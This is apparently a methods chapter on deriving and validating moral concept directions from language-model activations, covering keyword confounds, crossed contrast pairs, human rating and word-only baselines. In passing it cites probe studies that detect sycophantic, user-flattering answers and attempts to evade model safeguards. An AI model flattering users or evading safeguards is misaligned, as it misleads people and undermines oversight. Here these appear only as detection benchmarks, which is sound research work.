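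Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide data that fit this account well. They had language models write 2 million short stories about 1,036 concepts and their opposites, such as honesty and deception, and computed differences in means. Two vectors for the same concept, each from 8 different stories per side, had a typical cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. Under the formula above, the expected cosine for vectors from N stories is

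cos = |s|² / (|s|² + |ε|²/N)

Based on the figures for 8 stories, the predicted cosine for 128 stories is 0.91 to 0.93, the same range Scherbakov and colleagues observed. Vectors from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, slightly above the predicted 0.98.

The vectors from 8 stories already separated held-out stories quite well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) A direction that is mostly noise can therefore classify well. A stable direction is better, but stability only means that s dominates, and s contains everything the pairs have in common.

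Moral keywords are likely to differ from their neutral replacements in many ways besides moral content. Words such as "betrayed", "abused" and "humiliated" describe wrongs, but they are also negative and emotionally intense, and they describe what people do to one another. They may also differ in formality or style. If the neutral sentences are about weather or furniture, the direction will also separate texts about people from texts about things. In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) states the assumption behind minimal pairs, which is that the concept is the main systematic change across pairs and incidental changes average out. The assumption fails here because these other differences are systematic, even though they are unintended. Sood recommends checking whether sentiment, length or topic changes along with the direction.

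Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts built in the same way. The moral directions therefore share something beyond the difference between any concept and neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that this shared part is emotional salience. Differences in means contained more of it than probes did, with an average cosine of 0.41 against 0.22 at the first layer.

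Register also affected these directions. Reblitz-Richardson built 15 more directions from short moral dilemmas, and they clustered apart from the six foundation directions. This separation disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lay in the space spanned by the six foundations. It therefore probably came from the difference in register, since the dilemmas were narratives and the original sentences were plain statements.

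A direction can also be specific to one set of texts. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the foundation directions from vignettes published by other researchers, and their cosines with the original directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions reflect the model's own representations. This evidence is weak because a shared component such as unpleasantness would be enough to make the cosines positive. With only five vignettes per foundation, noise would make the cosines low even if both sets of texts captured the same concept.

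### Token, layer and template

The choice of token affects how much a concept direction reflects the keyword itself rather than the concept. In "She betrayed the woman", averaging over all tokens includes the activation at "betrayed". Using only the last token removes this most direct influence, but the layers may still have carried the keyword's identity forward to "woman". In "What she did was betrayal", the keyword is the last token, so using only that token gives the keyword the most influence it could have.

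Another option is max pooling, which takes the highest value in each dimension across all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that max pooling strengthens signals that are active in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers. Averaging resembles a dictionary's percentage score, since one keyword in a 400-word text has little effect. Max pooling is more like checking whether any keyword occurs, so longer texts have more chances to score high.

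No single way of combining tokens is best for every concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that last-token reading worked best for environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining tokens for 17 non-moral concepts, such as toxicity and academic tone. Last-token reading had an average AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.780 for the best method, but the gap was 0.04 to 0.11 for concepts of medium difficulty. The method for computing the direction had a larger effect, about 0.15.

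These figures measure how well a direction separates the classes, so we can't use them to determine which choice depends least on vocabulary. They do show that it is risky to compute a direction with one choice and apply it with another. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions at the last token and then applied them to every token, taking the maximum, which reduced accuracy in every case.

The choice of layer also affects how much a direction reflects vocabulary. According to *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), features such as spelling and script are largely fixed before the first layer, while semantic concepts take shape over later ones. Choosing a deep layer doesn't rule out vocabulary, because a language model has to produce a next word and its late layers therefore also carry information about particular words. In a medical direction described below, a component for the word "patients"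 appeared at three quarters of the model's depth but not at half depth.

Researchers often put each text into a template, such as "[phrase] is morally". If the template is the same on both sides of a pair, its words contribute equally and cancel. Scherbakov and colleagues tried five templates, including some that named both the concept and its opposite, and the resulting vectors had average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.97. But in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same samples with seven types of prompt and found cos similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

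The two results are compatible. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over the words of the same stories each time and changed only the text around them. Braun and colleagues used prompt types that changed where the contrast itself came from. In some, the two sides differed in the answer at the end of the prompt, and in others they differed in instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged a behaviour. With 200 to 500 samples, vectors from the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99 with one another, so each type gave a highly reproducible direction. Directions from different types could still be quite different despite having the same name.

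A template can also affect the direction even when both sides share it, because the words between the phrase and the last token may change what information from the phrase reaches that token. A cue word such as "morally" distorts the direction more if it appears on only one side. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* warns that if the control prompts use a different template, the difference between templates is counted as moral content.

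The same work examined internal features that separate moral from neutral prompts. It found that the features responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to moral phrases, but hardly responded when "Morally speaking" opened the sentence instead. The features mostly detected the word "morally" at the position where the researchers read the activation.

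### Evidence of off-target content

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) decomposed a difference in means into components. They paired similar activations from answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions, then subtracted one from the other in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network expresses each difference as a sum of a few learned components. To interpret a component, they steered a model with it and had GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed.

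In Llama-3.1-8B, four components of the medical vector passed the filters at layer 23. They corresponded to clinical treatment terms, references to research studies, immunology terms, and frequent use of the word "patients". The complete vector would probably classify medical texts well, and someone who saw only that vector might call it "medicine", even though one of its components corresponds to the use of a single word.

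Hiramatsu and colleagues present this as proof that such components exist, and it is only weak evidence of how common they are. The two sets of texts also differed in topic, style and vocabulary, so the vector could pick up more unrelated content than one built from minimal pairs. But minimal pairs built on keywords differ in vocabulary by design, and vocabulary is the difference of interest here.

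In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to clean concept vectors by amplifying the autoencoder features that best separate positive from negative examples and then recomputing the direction. This raised the steering success rate in Llama-3.1-8B by 2 to 16 percentage points for six concepts, including sycophancy and political speech. They tested each concept on 50 prompts, so 2 points is a single prompt, but the rate rose for every concept with both probes and differences in means. This suggests that noise made the original vectors less effective.

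This kind of cleaning would not remove a keyword. The filter ranks each feature by the difference between its average values in the two classes, relative to its variation within them, so a feature for a family of words that occurs in every positive example and no negative one would rank near the top. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) instead removes features whose meaning is irrelevant to the target behaviour. That could remove a feature for furniture from a betrayal direction, but a feature for the word "betrayed" would look relevant and stay.

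*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that most methods that work without labels find the most salient feature in the data, even when the prompt is about another one. In keyword pairs, the swapped word may well be the most salient difference.

### Which dictionary failures carry over

Context can help most with ambiguous words. A model, unlike a dictionary, can have different activations for "position" as a rank and as an opinion. But if all the training pairs use "position" to mean rank, the direction may still respond to both senses, because it was never trained to separate them. Word stems such as "happ*" are mostly not a problem because models have separate representations for whole words.

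Errors from negation and word order can also be fixed, but a token's activation can reflect only the words up to that point. In "She never betrayed the woman", "never" comes before the verb, so the activation at "betrayed" can reflect it. In "She betrayed the woman, people said, but it wasn't true", the correction comes too late to change the activations at "betrayed" and "woman". An average over all tokens still includes those activations, while the activation at the last token can reflect the whole sentence.

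The same applies to reported speech. If a politician quotes an opponent's demand for "fair digital markets" and names the opponent only afterwards, the activation at "fair" can't contain the attribution. This error would remain even if the model tracked the speaker perfectly, as long as the pairs never contrast a speaker's own view with a quoted one.

Concept directions, like keyword dictionaries, can include words that are only loosely associated with a concept. MFD 2.0 assigns "father" to authority, and a researcher who writes pairs about obeying and defying fathers would build the same association into a direction. Even without such pairs, if fathers and authority often occur together in the model's training text, their representations may overlap, and texts about fathers will then score higher on authority. A dictionary's author can read the list and delete the entry, but nobody can spot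 the association by reading a vector of several thousand numbers.

A direction can improve most on a dictionary in texts that have moral content but no moral words. *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interaction. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes earlier research in which people's use of care, fairness and purity words tracked their moral concerns, but their use of authority and loyalty words didn't. Methods that used all words predicted people's concerns better than explicitly moral words did. A direction can in principle give "barrier-free accessibility" a high score if the model connects it with fairness. In the invented example, however, the concept without the keyword scored only 0.32, well below the threshold, so a direction can miss the same texts as the dictionary.

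Translation is less of a problem. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed the vectors without one of their five languages, the median AUROC on stories in that language was still at least 0.997. Those vectors can't depend on the spelling of particular words. They could still respond to a keyword's meaning or to how negative a story is, since both also transfer between languages.

Differences between domains do matter here, because texts from a new domain may mix keywords and moral content in different proportions. Scherbakov and colleagues built their directions from whole stories rather than swapped words, then searched real conversations and web pages for texts that scored high on each concept. They found at least one clear example of every concept for each of three model families, which is encouraging. But they checked only the top-scoring texts, so we don't know how many relevant texts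 scored low, and a direction that detected keywords could also pass this test.

Directions also have problems that dictionaries don't. A dictionary needs only a list of words for the construct, but a direction also needs negative examples, which help define what it measures. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit. In the "moral valence" pairs from *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the negative texts described bad conduct instead of morally neutral events. The resulting direction was stable and separated the pairs cleanly, but it ran from bad to good. A report of a massacre would score lower than a weather forecast, so the direction is useless for finding moral content.

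Choosing keywords is also a problem for older vector methods. Studies of social bias have long computed directions from pairs of seed words in fixed word vectors. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) examines claims that such directions change with which seeds are chosen, how similar they are and how they are paired. Pairing can't affect a difference in means when the word vectors are fixed and the sentences are equally long, because the two means stay the same. It can matter for methods that analyse each pair's difference separately, and for contextual models, where a keyword's vector depends on the sentence around it.

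### What the dictionary studies imply

A dictionary's score is unreliable when its words are poor signs of the construct. Keyword pairs differ because their labels are correct. "She betrayed the woman," for example, does describe a wrong. A direction that had learned only the words would still make many errors on real text, where moral words and moral content often occur without each other. But the dictionary studies can't show that any given direction has learned only the words, because how much a direction reflects vocabulary depends on the model, the layer and the pairs.

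Some evidence also suggests that models represent more than vocabulary. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the arrangement of moral foundation directions matched human moral perception, although human perception of moral texts also depends partly on their words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* used a stricter test, with 23 sets of phrases that share nearly all their words, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". The first is a moral matter, while the second is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on other phrases identified the moral phrase about 90 percent of the time.

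A list of moral words couldn't do that, because neither phrase contains a moral word. The models must therefore have information about what is morally at stake. But this classifier was trained on phrases that contrasted moral matters with other kinds of norms, so the result doesn't show that a direction built from keyword pairs would capture the same information.

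## Writing contrast pairs that separate a moral concept from its words

In keyword pairs, the moral concept always appears with its vocabulary, and no method of computing a direction reliably separates the two afterwards, so the researcher has to separate them when writing the pairs. That involves deciding what "moral" should mean, listing the features that usually accompany it, writing pairs that break each of those associations, having people rate the pairs, and holding out test items of a different kind.

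### Deciding what should differ

The definition of a concept determines which texts belong on each side of a contrast pair. If "moral" means that a text is about a moral matter, "She lied to protect her brother" and "She lied to humiliate her brother" are both positive examples and don't form a contrast. If it means wrongdoing, the second sentence is positive, but the first is disputable because some people think lying is wrong whatever the motive. Reinig and colleagues found that only 22 of 54 papers presenting new resources for moral text analysis had published their annotation guidelines. About half of those guidelines were no longer than a page, and many gave coders no workable definition of morality. A usable definition could be as short as "someone breaks another person's trust, whether or not the writer objects", followed by a few borderline cases.

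The researcher then lists everything else that might distinguish the two sides, starting with the keywords and their synonyms. The list usually includes length, sentiment and topic, and Sood adds perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Reblitz-Richardson warns that a probe may learn whether a sentence is about a person or a circuit. Neutral sentences also need checking. In an early version of Reblitz-Richardson's data, some of them accidentally had moral content, and results for liberty were unstable until those sentences were removed.

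A difference in length can also separate two categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives word counts for 1,325 short scenarios. Loyalty violations average 14.7 words (standard deviation 1.5) and breaches of social norms average 11.9 (standard deviation 1.8), though the paper describes the averages as comparable across categories. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, a random loyalty violation is longer than a random norm breach about 88 percent of the time, so a direction that tracked only length would separate these two categories well.

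### Six kinds of pair

Each kind of pair below holds a different feature fixed. The first sentence in each example contains the concept, which is fairness in the fourth row and wrongdoing in the others.

| Kind of pair | Example | Held fixed | Still confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word swap | "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" | grammar and all other words | keyword, valence, topic |
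| Same words, roles exchanged | "Ann stole the ring and the judge jailed Ben, not Ann" / "Ann stole the ring and the judge jailed Ann, not Ben" | every word | word order, last name mentioned |
| Same action, different motive or target | "She copied his key to read his letters" / "She copied his key to water his plants" | the action | words for the motive or target |
| Keyword with and without its moral sense | "They had a fair trial" / "They had fair weather" | the keyword | topic, neighbouring words |
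| Negated or reported keyword | "She betrayed the woman" / "She never betrayed the woman" | keyword and topic | the negating or reporting words |
| Moral scenario without moral words | "He took coins from the busker's hat" / "He put coins in the busker's hat" | people and setting, absence of keywords | words for the act, valence |

Exchanging the roles defeats any method that only counts words, but the sentences still end in different names, which matters if the researcher reads the activation at the last token. Adding a second pair with Ben as the thief balances the names. A probe could still succeed by checking whether the thief and the prisoner have the same name, so the set also needs other stories. Reblitz-Richardson has a category called "role reversal", but its published examples swap words instead. In one, a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. Accepting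 the gift looks like bribery in both versions, but only the "guilty" version is labelled immoral.

Pairs that differ in motive work best when they describe the motive in ordinary words. A probe could separate "to protect" from "to humiliate" by valence alone, because "humiliate" is a negative word. "Read his letters" is more neutral, and the researcher can make it useless as a cue by also using it for a good motive, as in "She visited her blind neighbour to read his letters to him".

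Keyword pairs lack examples where the keyword appears without the moral concept. Phrases such as "fair weather" and "harmless error" (a legal term for a court's mistake that didn't affect the outcome) supply them. These phrases should cover many subjects, because if every non-moral use of "fair" is about the weather, the direction may end up detecting weather.

The right label for a negated keyword depends on how the concept is defined, as it does with dictionary scores. The same is true of a reported keyword, as in "The newspaper said she betrayed the woman". The word "never" can become a cue for innocence, so some pairs should use it in the sentence that describes a wrong, as in "She never paid the nanny".

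### The crossed design

Combining these kinds of pair gives a crossed design, which contains all four combinations of keyword and concept. For betrayal of trust, one set might be:

| | Trust betrayed | No trust betrayed |
|---|---|---|
| With "betrayed" | "His letter betrayed her secret" | "His letter betrayed his age" |
| Without "betrayed" | "His letter told her rivals what she had confided" | "His letter told her parents what she had cooked" |

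Psychologists use such designs to study moral judgment. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, a brain-stimulation study, crossed whether a character intended harm with whether harm occurred. All its stories had the same three-part structure, and the two characters in each had the same gender and equally common names.

We can use a crossed set to measure how strongly an existing direction responds to the keyword and to the concept. In the invented example from earlier, the direction computed from keyword pairs gave these projections:

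| | Concept present | Concept absent | Concept effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword present | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.31 |
| Keyword absent | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| **Keyword effect** | 2.84 | 2.85 | |

Averaging the two differences for each factor gives

keyword effect = [(3.16 − 0.32) + (2.85 − 0)] / 2 ≈ 2.85

concept effect = [(3.16 − 2.85) + (0.32 − 0)] / 2 ≈ 0.32

The direction responds about nine times as strongly to the keyword as to the concept. The two estimates of each effect agree, apart from rounding, because the example adds the two shifts. In a real model, "betrayed" may have a larger effect when used in its moral sense, so all four averages are worth reporting.

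The same four cells also yield a better direction. We subtract the activations without the concept from those with it, keeping the keyword constant:

with the keyword: (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1)

without the keyword: (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (0, 1)

The average is (0, 1), which is the shift the concept causes. Both texts with the concept now project to 1 and both without it to 0, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four correctly.

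This works only if keywords are equally common on both sides. If a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative examples contain a keyword, the difference in means is (3(p − q), 1). The keyword alone then scores 9(p − q) and the concept alone scores 1, so the keyword scores higher whenever p − q is more than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. Adding a few crossed pairs to a large set of keyword pairs would hardly help. In this example, crossed pairs would have to make up more than eight ninths of the set before the concept scored higher.

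Crossing controls only for the factors that the researcher crosses. Adding valence as a third factor doubles the cells from four to eight, and some are hard to fill. A cheerful description of a cruel act, for example, tends to sound sarcastic or sinister.

### Material with few moral words

Writers can take some scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a 2015 set of 132 one-sentence scenarios that is probably the best existing source of moral content with few moral words. Most describe an act that violates one foundation, and 16 describe behaviour that is odd but not wrong, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes several, including a boy who jumps a queue because his friend works there (fairness) and a zoo trainer who jabs a dolphin to make it perform (care).

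About 30 people rated each scenario and chose the main reason, if any, why the act was wrong. A scenario was kept only if at least 60 percent chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 percent chose any other. The scenarios also leave out the words in the answer options, such as "betrayal" and "degrading", so that people couldn't answer by matching words. The one exception is a fairness scenario that contains "cheating".

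The vignettes also have confounds. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated their emotional response to the moral violations at 1.6 to 2.3 on average, but their response to the odd behaviour at 0.5. A direction from violations to odd behaviour could therefore track emotional intensity. Comparing violations of one foundation with violations of the others removes much of this difference, but can't produce a direction for moral content in general.

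Topics can also introduce new keywords. When the makers analysed which scenarios people judged alike, the liberty scenarios that clearly belonged together all involved parents coercing children or men coercing their wives or girlfriends. A direction built from those scenarios might respond to the words "wife" and "daughter". To rule this out, we could write controls about the same people, such as a man asking his wife which coat she prefers.

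*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used GPT-5-mini to expand the vignettes to about 200 or more per category, and human experts reviewed the additions. The paper's sentiment check found no uniform negative shift. Loyalty violations scored as more positive than breaches of social norms (+0.21 against +0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1). But VADER, the program used for scoring, relies largely on a list of positive and negative words, so it can miss the unpleasantness of acts described in ordinary words, as they are in the vignettes.

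### Blocklists and pairs written by models

Banning strong moral words from the pairs doesn't remove every word cue. Reblitz-Richardson excluded 47 such words, including "murder" and "torture", from 200 pairs in which the main action stays the same. A classifier given only the words still reached 63 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "deprive" all occur in the published examples, so they weren't on the list. A longer list would exclude them, but milder words would then become the best remaining cues.

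Even a perfect blocklist would fill only the half of the crossed design whose texts contain no keywords, so it can't show how a direction responds to a keyword used in a non-moral sense. It is useful for catching mistakes in that half, but the cells that should contain keywords need an equally careful list of required words.

Language models can write thousands of pairs cheaply, but they may reuse a few words for each concept, though the evidence for this is indirect. Reblitz-Richardson took the 240 single-word pairs from a pool of 1,200 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from human examples. Automatic checks covered length, similarity, keywords and duplicates, and a language model judged the neutral sentences. A word-only classifier still reached 86 percent accuracy on the moral pairs, which suggests that the same telltale words recur in many of them. People writing single-word swaps might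 repeat themselves just as much, because the format calls for an obvious moral verb.

Model-written examples can also fail because they change too little of the original text. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech on original texts and counterfactual edits, which change a text just enough to reverse its label. Human edits were the most useful overall for classifying data from other sources, and ChatGPT's came a close second. Two other models did worse, mainly because many of their edits were too small to reverse the label. For example, one model turned a complaint about female engineering teachers into one about "female managers teachers", which is still sexist.

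Models have improved greatly since 2023 and probably make this mistake less often. But Sen and colleagues didn't examine repeated vocabulary, so we can't tell from their results whether models overuse certain words. A direct test would give people and models the same instructions and count how many different keywords each group used. In the meantime, a researcher can limit each keyword to one or two pairs and ask people to rewrite the rest.

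### Having people rate the pairs

The writer of a pair knows its intended label, so other people need to check that label. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* provides a good example. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories, the expected results, or that the pairs formed groups. They chose the better version in each pair and said how much worse the other was. They also said whether anyone's conduct was being judged and, if so, rated from 0 to 3 how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence.

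The researchers set the criteria for keeping pairs before collecting any ratings. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the intended better version, and at least four had to identify the intended type of standard. The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for all others. 227 pairs met these criteria and 15 did not. In the rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one, which the writers had evidently not noticed.

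Agreement among four of five annotators is weak evidence by itself. If annotators guessed between two equally good versions, at least four would choose the intended one about 19 percent of the time (6/32). Requiring eight out of ten would reduce this to about 5 percent. The other conditions made the actual rule stricter, but a study that asks only which version is better should use more than five annotators.

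Having people rate some sentences without seeing the paired version also helps, because a probe scores one text at a time and seeing both versions draws attention to the difference between them. If people notice what is wrong in a sentence only when they see its counterpart, a low probe score is hardly an error. Raters can also score how pleasant and how natural each sentence is, so that the researcher can check whether either is a confound.

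People disagree about morality partly because their values differ. The makers of the vignettes recruited equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. A researcher with a less balanced group should at least record the raters' views and check whether the labels depend on them. The researcher can keep pairs on which groups disagree, but should give them a label such as "conservatives see a violation of authority" instead of "authority".

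Checking items one at a time may also miss problems. After the vignettes had passed the classification test, researchers asked several hundred people how wrong each act was and checked whether ratings of vignettes written for the same foundation varied together. Only 90 vignettes passed both tests. Ratings of some fairness vignettes varied with ratings of the authority vignettes instead, including several in which children or students deceived an adult in charge.

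### Keeping back a different kind of test

Some of the material should be only for testing, and it should differ from the training pairs in more than wording. For example, a researcher might compute a direction from pairs whose members differ in motive, then test it on exchanged roles, "fair weather" phrases and the vignettes. Ideally, someone else would write the test items, because a probe can learn a writer's habits.

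Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a similar approach for language tests in general. They were concerned that a model could exploit accidental patterns in a dataset and still do well on test items from the same dataset. In one collection of sentence pairs, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared when the first sentence implied the second. They therefore had experts make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. Models did worse on these contrast sets for ten datasets, by up to 25 percent.

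Several of their rules apply to moral pairs. The people who defined the task should write the edits, and they shouldn't look at a model's answers while writing, since this would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses. The edited items should also stay out of the training data, where they could introduce new shortcuts.

Gardner and colleagues count a contrast set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. The invented direction has an ordinary accuracy of 50 percent on the four crossed cases, but scores 0 on this stricter measure. Even a good probe will score lower. For example, if it gets each item right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right about 66 percent of the time.

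A direction that fails on these items doesn't track the concept as intended. Success is weaker evidence, as Gardner and colleagues also say of their sets, because no finite collection covers every way a sentence could change.

### The cost of harder pairs

Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can write 1,000 good test items in about a week, though the time varies greatly between tasks. Moral pairs can take longer. Reblitz-Richardson needed about five rounds of rewriting for the 200 pairs because changing what an act means usually requires changing several words, but the pairs were supposed to share at least 60 percent of their content words. One resulting sentence describes keeping a secret "to keep his sister hurt today", which nobody would normally say, so a probe might separate that pair by its odd wording.

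Harder pairs also give a weaker signal. In the invented example, the shift between the two sides has a squared length of 10 for keyword pairs (3² + 1²) but 1 for pairs that hold the keyword constant. If the noise is the same, the earlier formula for the agreement between two estimates of a direction implies that the researcher needs ten times as many of the harder pairs to get an equally stable direction. The noise may be greater in practice, because people disagree more about whether copying a key was wrong than about whether betrayal was. Fifty careful pairs may therefore give a direction that is less biased toward vocabulary but too unstable to use.

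Some moral concepts may not be fully separable from their words. "Murder" already means a wrongful killing, so it is hard to write a sentence that uses the word literally without the concept. A sentence about a "murder of crows" or a spelling lesson removes the wrong, but it also changes the sense or use of the word. With slurs, the wrong consists largely of calling someone by the word, so a bland paraphrase of the insult may not be the same wrong. For such concepts, it is better to leave a cell of the crossed design empty and report the gap than to fill it with sentences that readers would not recognise as examples.

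## Comparing a probe with word-based baselines and testing it on unseen words

Even carefully built pairs contain some word cues, so a probe's accuracy alone is little evidence that it measures a moral concept. We can compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words, and test both models on words and phrasings not in the training data. The usual baseline, word counts, is too weak for moral pairs because a probe can beat it just by using similarities in meaning between words.

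### Word-only baselines

The standard lexical baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but its input is a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. In its simplest form, the number for a word is

weight = (occurrences in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

In a set of 400 texts, a word that occurs in all 400 gets a weight of 0. A single occurrence of a word found in only four texts gets log(100), or about 4.6. Training then determines how strongly each word predicts the label.

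*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how to compare a probe fairly with word-based baselines. The probe and the baselines classified prompts as safe or unsafe using the same eight folds (parts of the data that take turns as the test set while the classifier trains on the rest). The four baselines used single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. Character sequences did best of the four, so a comparison with single words alone would have made the probe look better.

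Probes sometimes perform only slightly better than word-based baselines. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect answers that flatter the user. For the model Gemma-3-12B, words alone gave an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, and the probe was only 0.01 to 0.03 better. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns reached 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic texts and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For sentiment, they reached only 0.83, while activations reached 0.97, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

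The word-count baseline's score also depends on the amount of training data. For toxicity, it rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled texts to 0.90 with about 5,000. A word-count classifier has to learn what each word indicates from the labelled texts, whereas a language model has already learned which words have similar meanings. Moral probes are often trained on only a few hundred sentences, so part of their advantage over word counts may come from this prior knowledge of word meanings rather than from context.

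### Splitting the data and holding words out

Both halves of a pair should be in the same fold. Suppose the training data include "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", labelled moral, and the test data include its partner, which has "humiliate" instead of "protect". A word-count classifier learns to associate "lied", "parents" and "brother" with the moral label, so it will tend to wrongly label the partner moral. Assigning sentences to folds at random can therefore push the baseline below 50 percent and make the probe look better by comparison.

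Reblitz-Richardson keeps pairs together when computing the baseline and reports the larger of accuracy and 1 minus accuracy. Taking the larger value gives a classifier credit for separating the classes even if it labels them backwards. It also raises the average score for random guessing to about 0.54 on 100 sentences.

For each keyword, such as "betray", leave-one-keyword-out testing removes every pair that contains a form of that word from the training data, then tests on those pairs. If neither "betrayed" nor "greeted" occurs in the training data, a word-count classifier has no weight for either word and gives "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" the same score. It therefore labels both sentences the same way and gets one of the two right, which is 50 percent accuracy.

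We can also use this reasoning to estimate how much vocabulary a dataset repeats. Suppose a share s of the test pairs contains a swapped word that also occurs in the training data. Even if the classifier gets all of those pairs right, its accuracy can't exceed

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

Word counts reached 86 percent accuracy on Reblitz-Richardson's single-word pairs. If the swapped word is the only difference within each pair, at least 72 percent of the pairs must have shared a swapped word with the training data.

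A probe can exceed 50 percent accuracy on unseen keywords because "betrayed" has a similar vector to "deceived", which was in the training data. Leave-one-keyword-out testing can therefore rule out that the probe memorised individual words, but not that it learned a family of related words. Holding out whole groups of synonyms is a stricter test, although words from different groups can still share features such as negative connotations.

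Other tests change more than the keyword. Leave-one-construction-out testing holds back a whole kind of pair from training, such as pairs that swap roles. A paraphrase test rewords the test items without changing their moral content or adding moral keywords. Test items can also contain misleading keywords, such as "fair" in "fair weather". The baseline needs the same tests, because a drop in the probe's accuracy may only mean that the new items are harder.

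### When single-word and compositional pairs become decodable

Reblitz-Richardson used some of these tests to study how moral information develops as OLMo-2 1B is trained. The model's developer publishes copies saved during training, and Reblitz-Richardson trained probes at all 16 layers of 37 copies, from step 0 to step 36,000. The onset is the first copy in which the probes' accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 70 percent.

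There were four sets of pairs. The compositional set contains the 200 pairs described earlier. Each pair involves a change of motive, target, consequence or role.

| Set | Example of the difference | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Word-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
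| Compositional moral | lied "to protect" / lied "to humiliate" | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

Sets whose labels are easier to predict from words became decodable earlier, whether or not they were about morality, and the order of the onsets exactly matches the order of the baselines. The order therefore doesn't establish that the model learned moral words first and moral content later, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat it as evidence of compositional encoding.

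The margins at onset are also unimpressive. At step 1,000, the single-word probes averaged 0.76, below the 0.86 for word counts. At step 5,000, the compositional probes averaged 0.709, about 8 points above their baseline but short of Reblitz-Richardson's own standard of at least 10. The compositional onset also varied between steps 4,000 and 7,000 depending on which pairs were in the test set.

The main evidence for compositional encoding comes from leave-one-construction-out tests on the fully trained model. Probes trained on three of the four constructions averaged 0.848 on the fourth, with results between 0.80 and 0.91, while a word-count baseline averaged 0.598. Each average covers 400 sentences, which gives a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the 25-point gap between the probes and the baseline is too large to be due to chance. The probes did almost as well on an unseen construction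 as on unseen pairs from familiar ones (0.858).

On role reversal, the word-only baseline scored 0.57, close to guessing under the scoring rule above. Probes trained on the other three constructions scored 0.81.

Transfer to unseen constructions also developed earlier than the onset given in the table. It rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000, passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. The table's onset is probably later because its figures average over all layers, including those where the information is hard to read. The delay between moral words and compositional content therefore depends on how one measures it.

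"Fragility" in the paper's title refers to a different measurement. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that brought a probe's accuracy below 60 percent. For the single-word probes, this amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the fall disappeared after Reblitz-Richardson corrected for the size of the activations.

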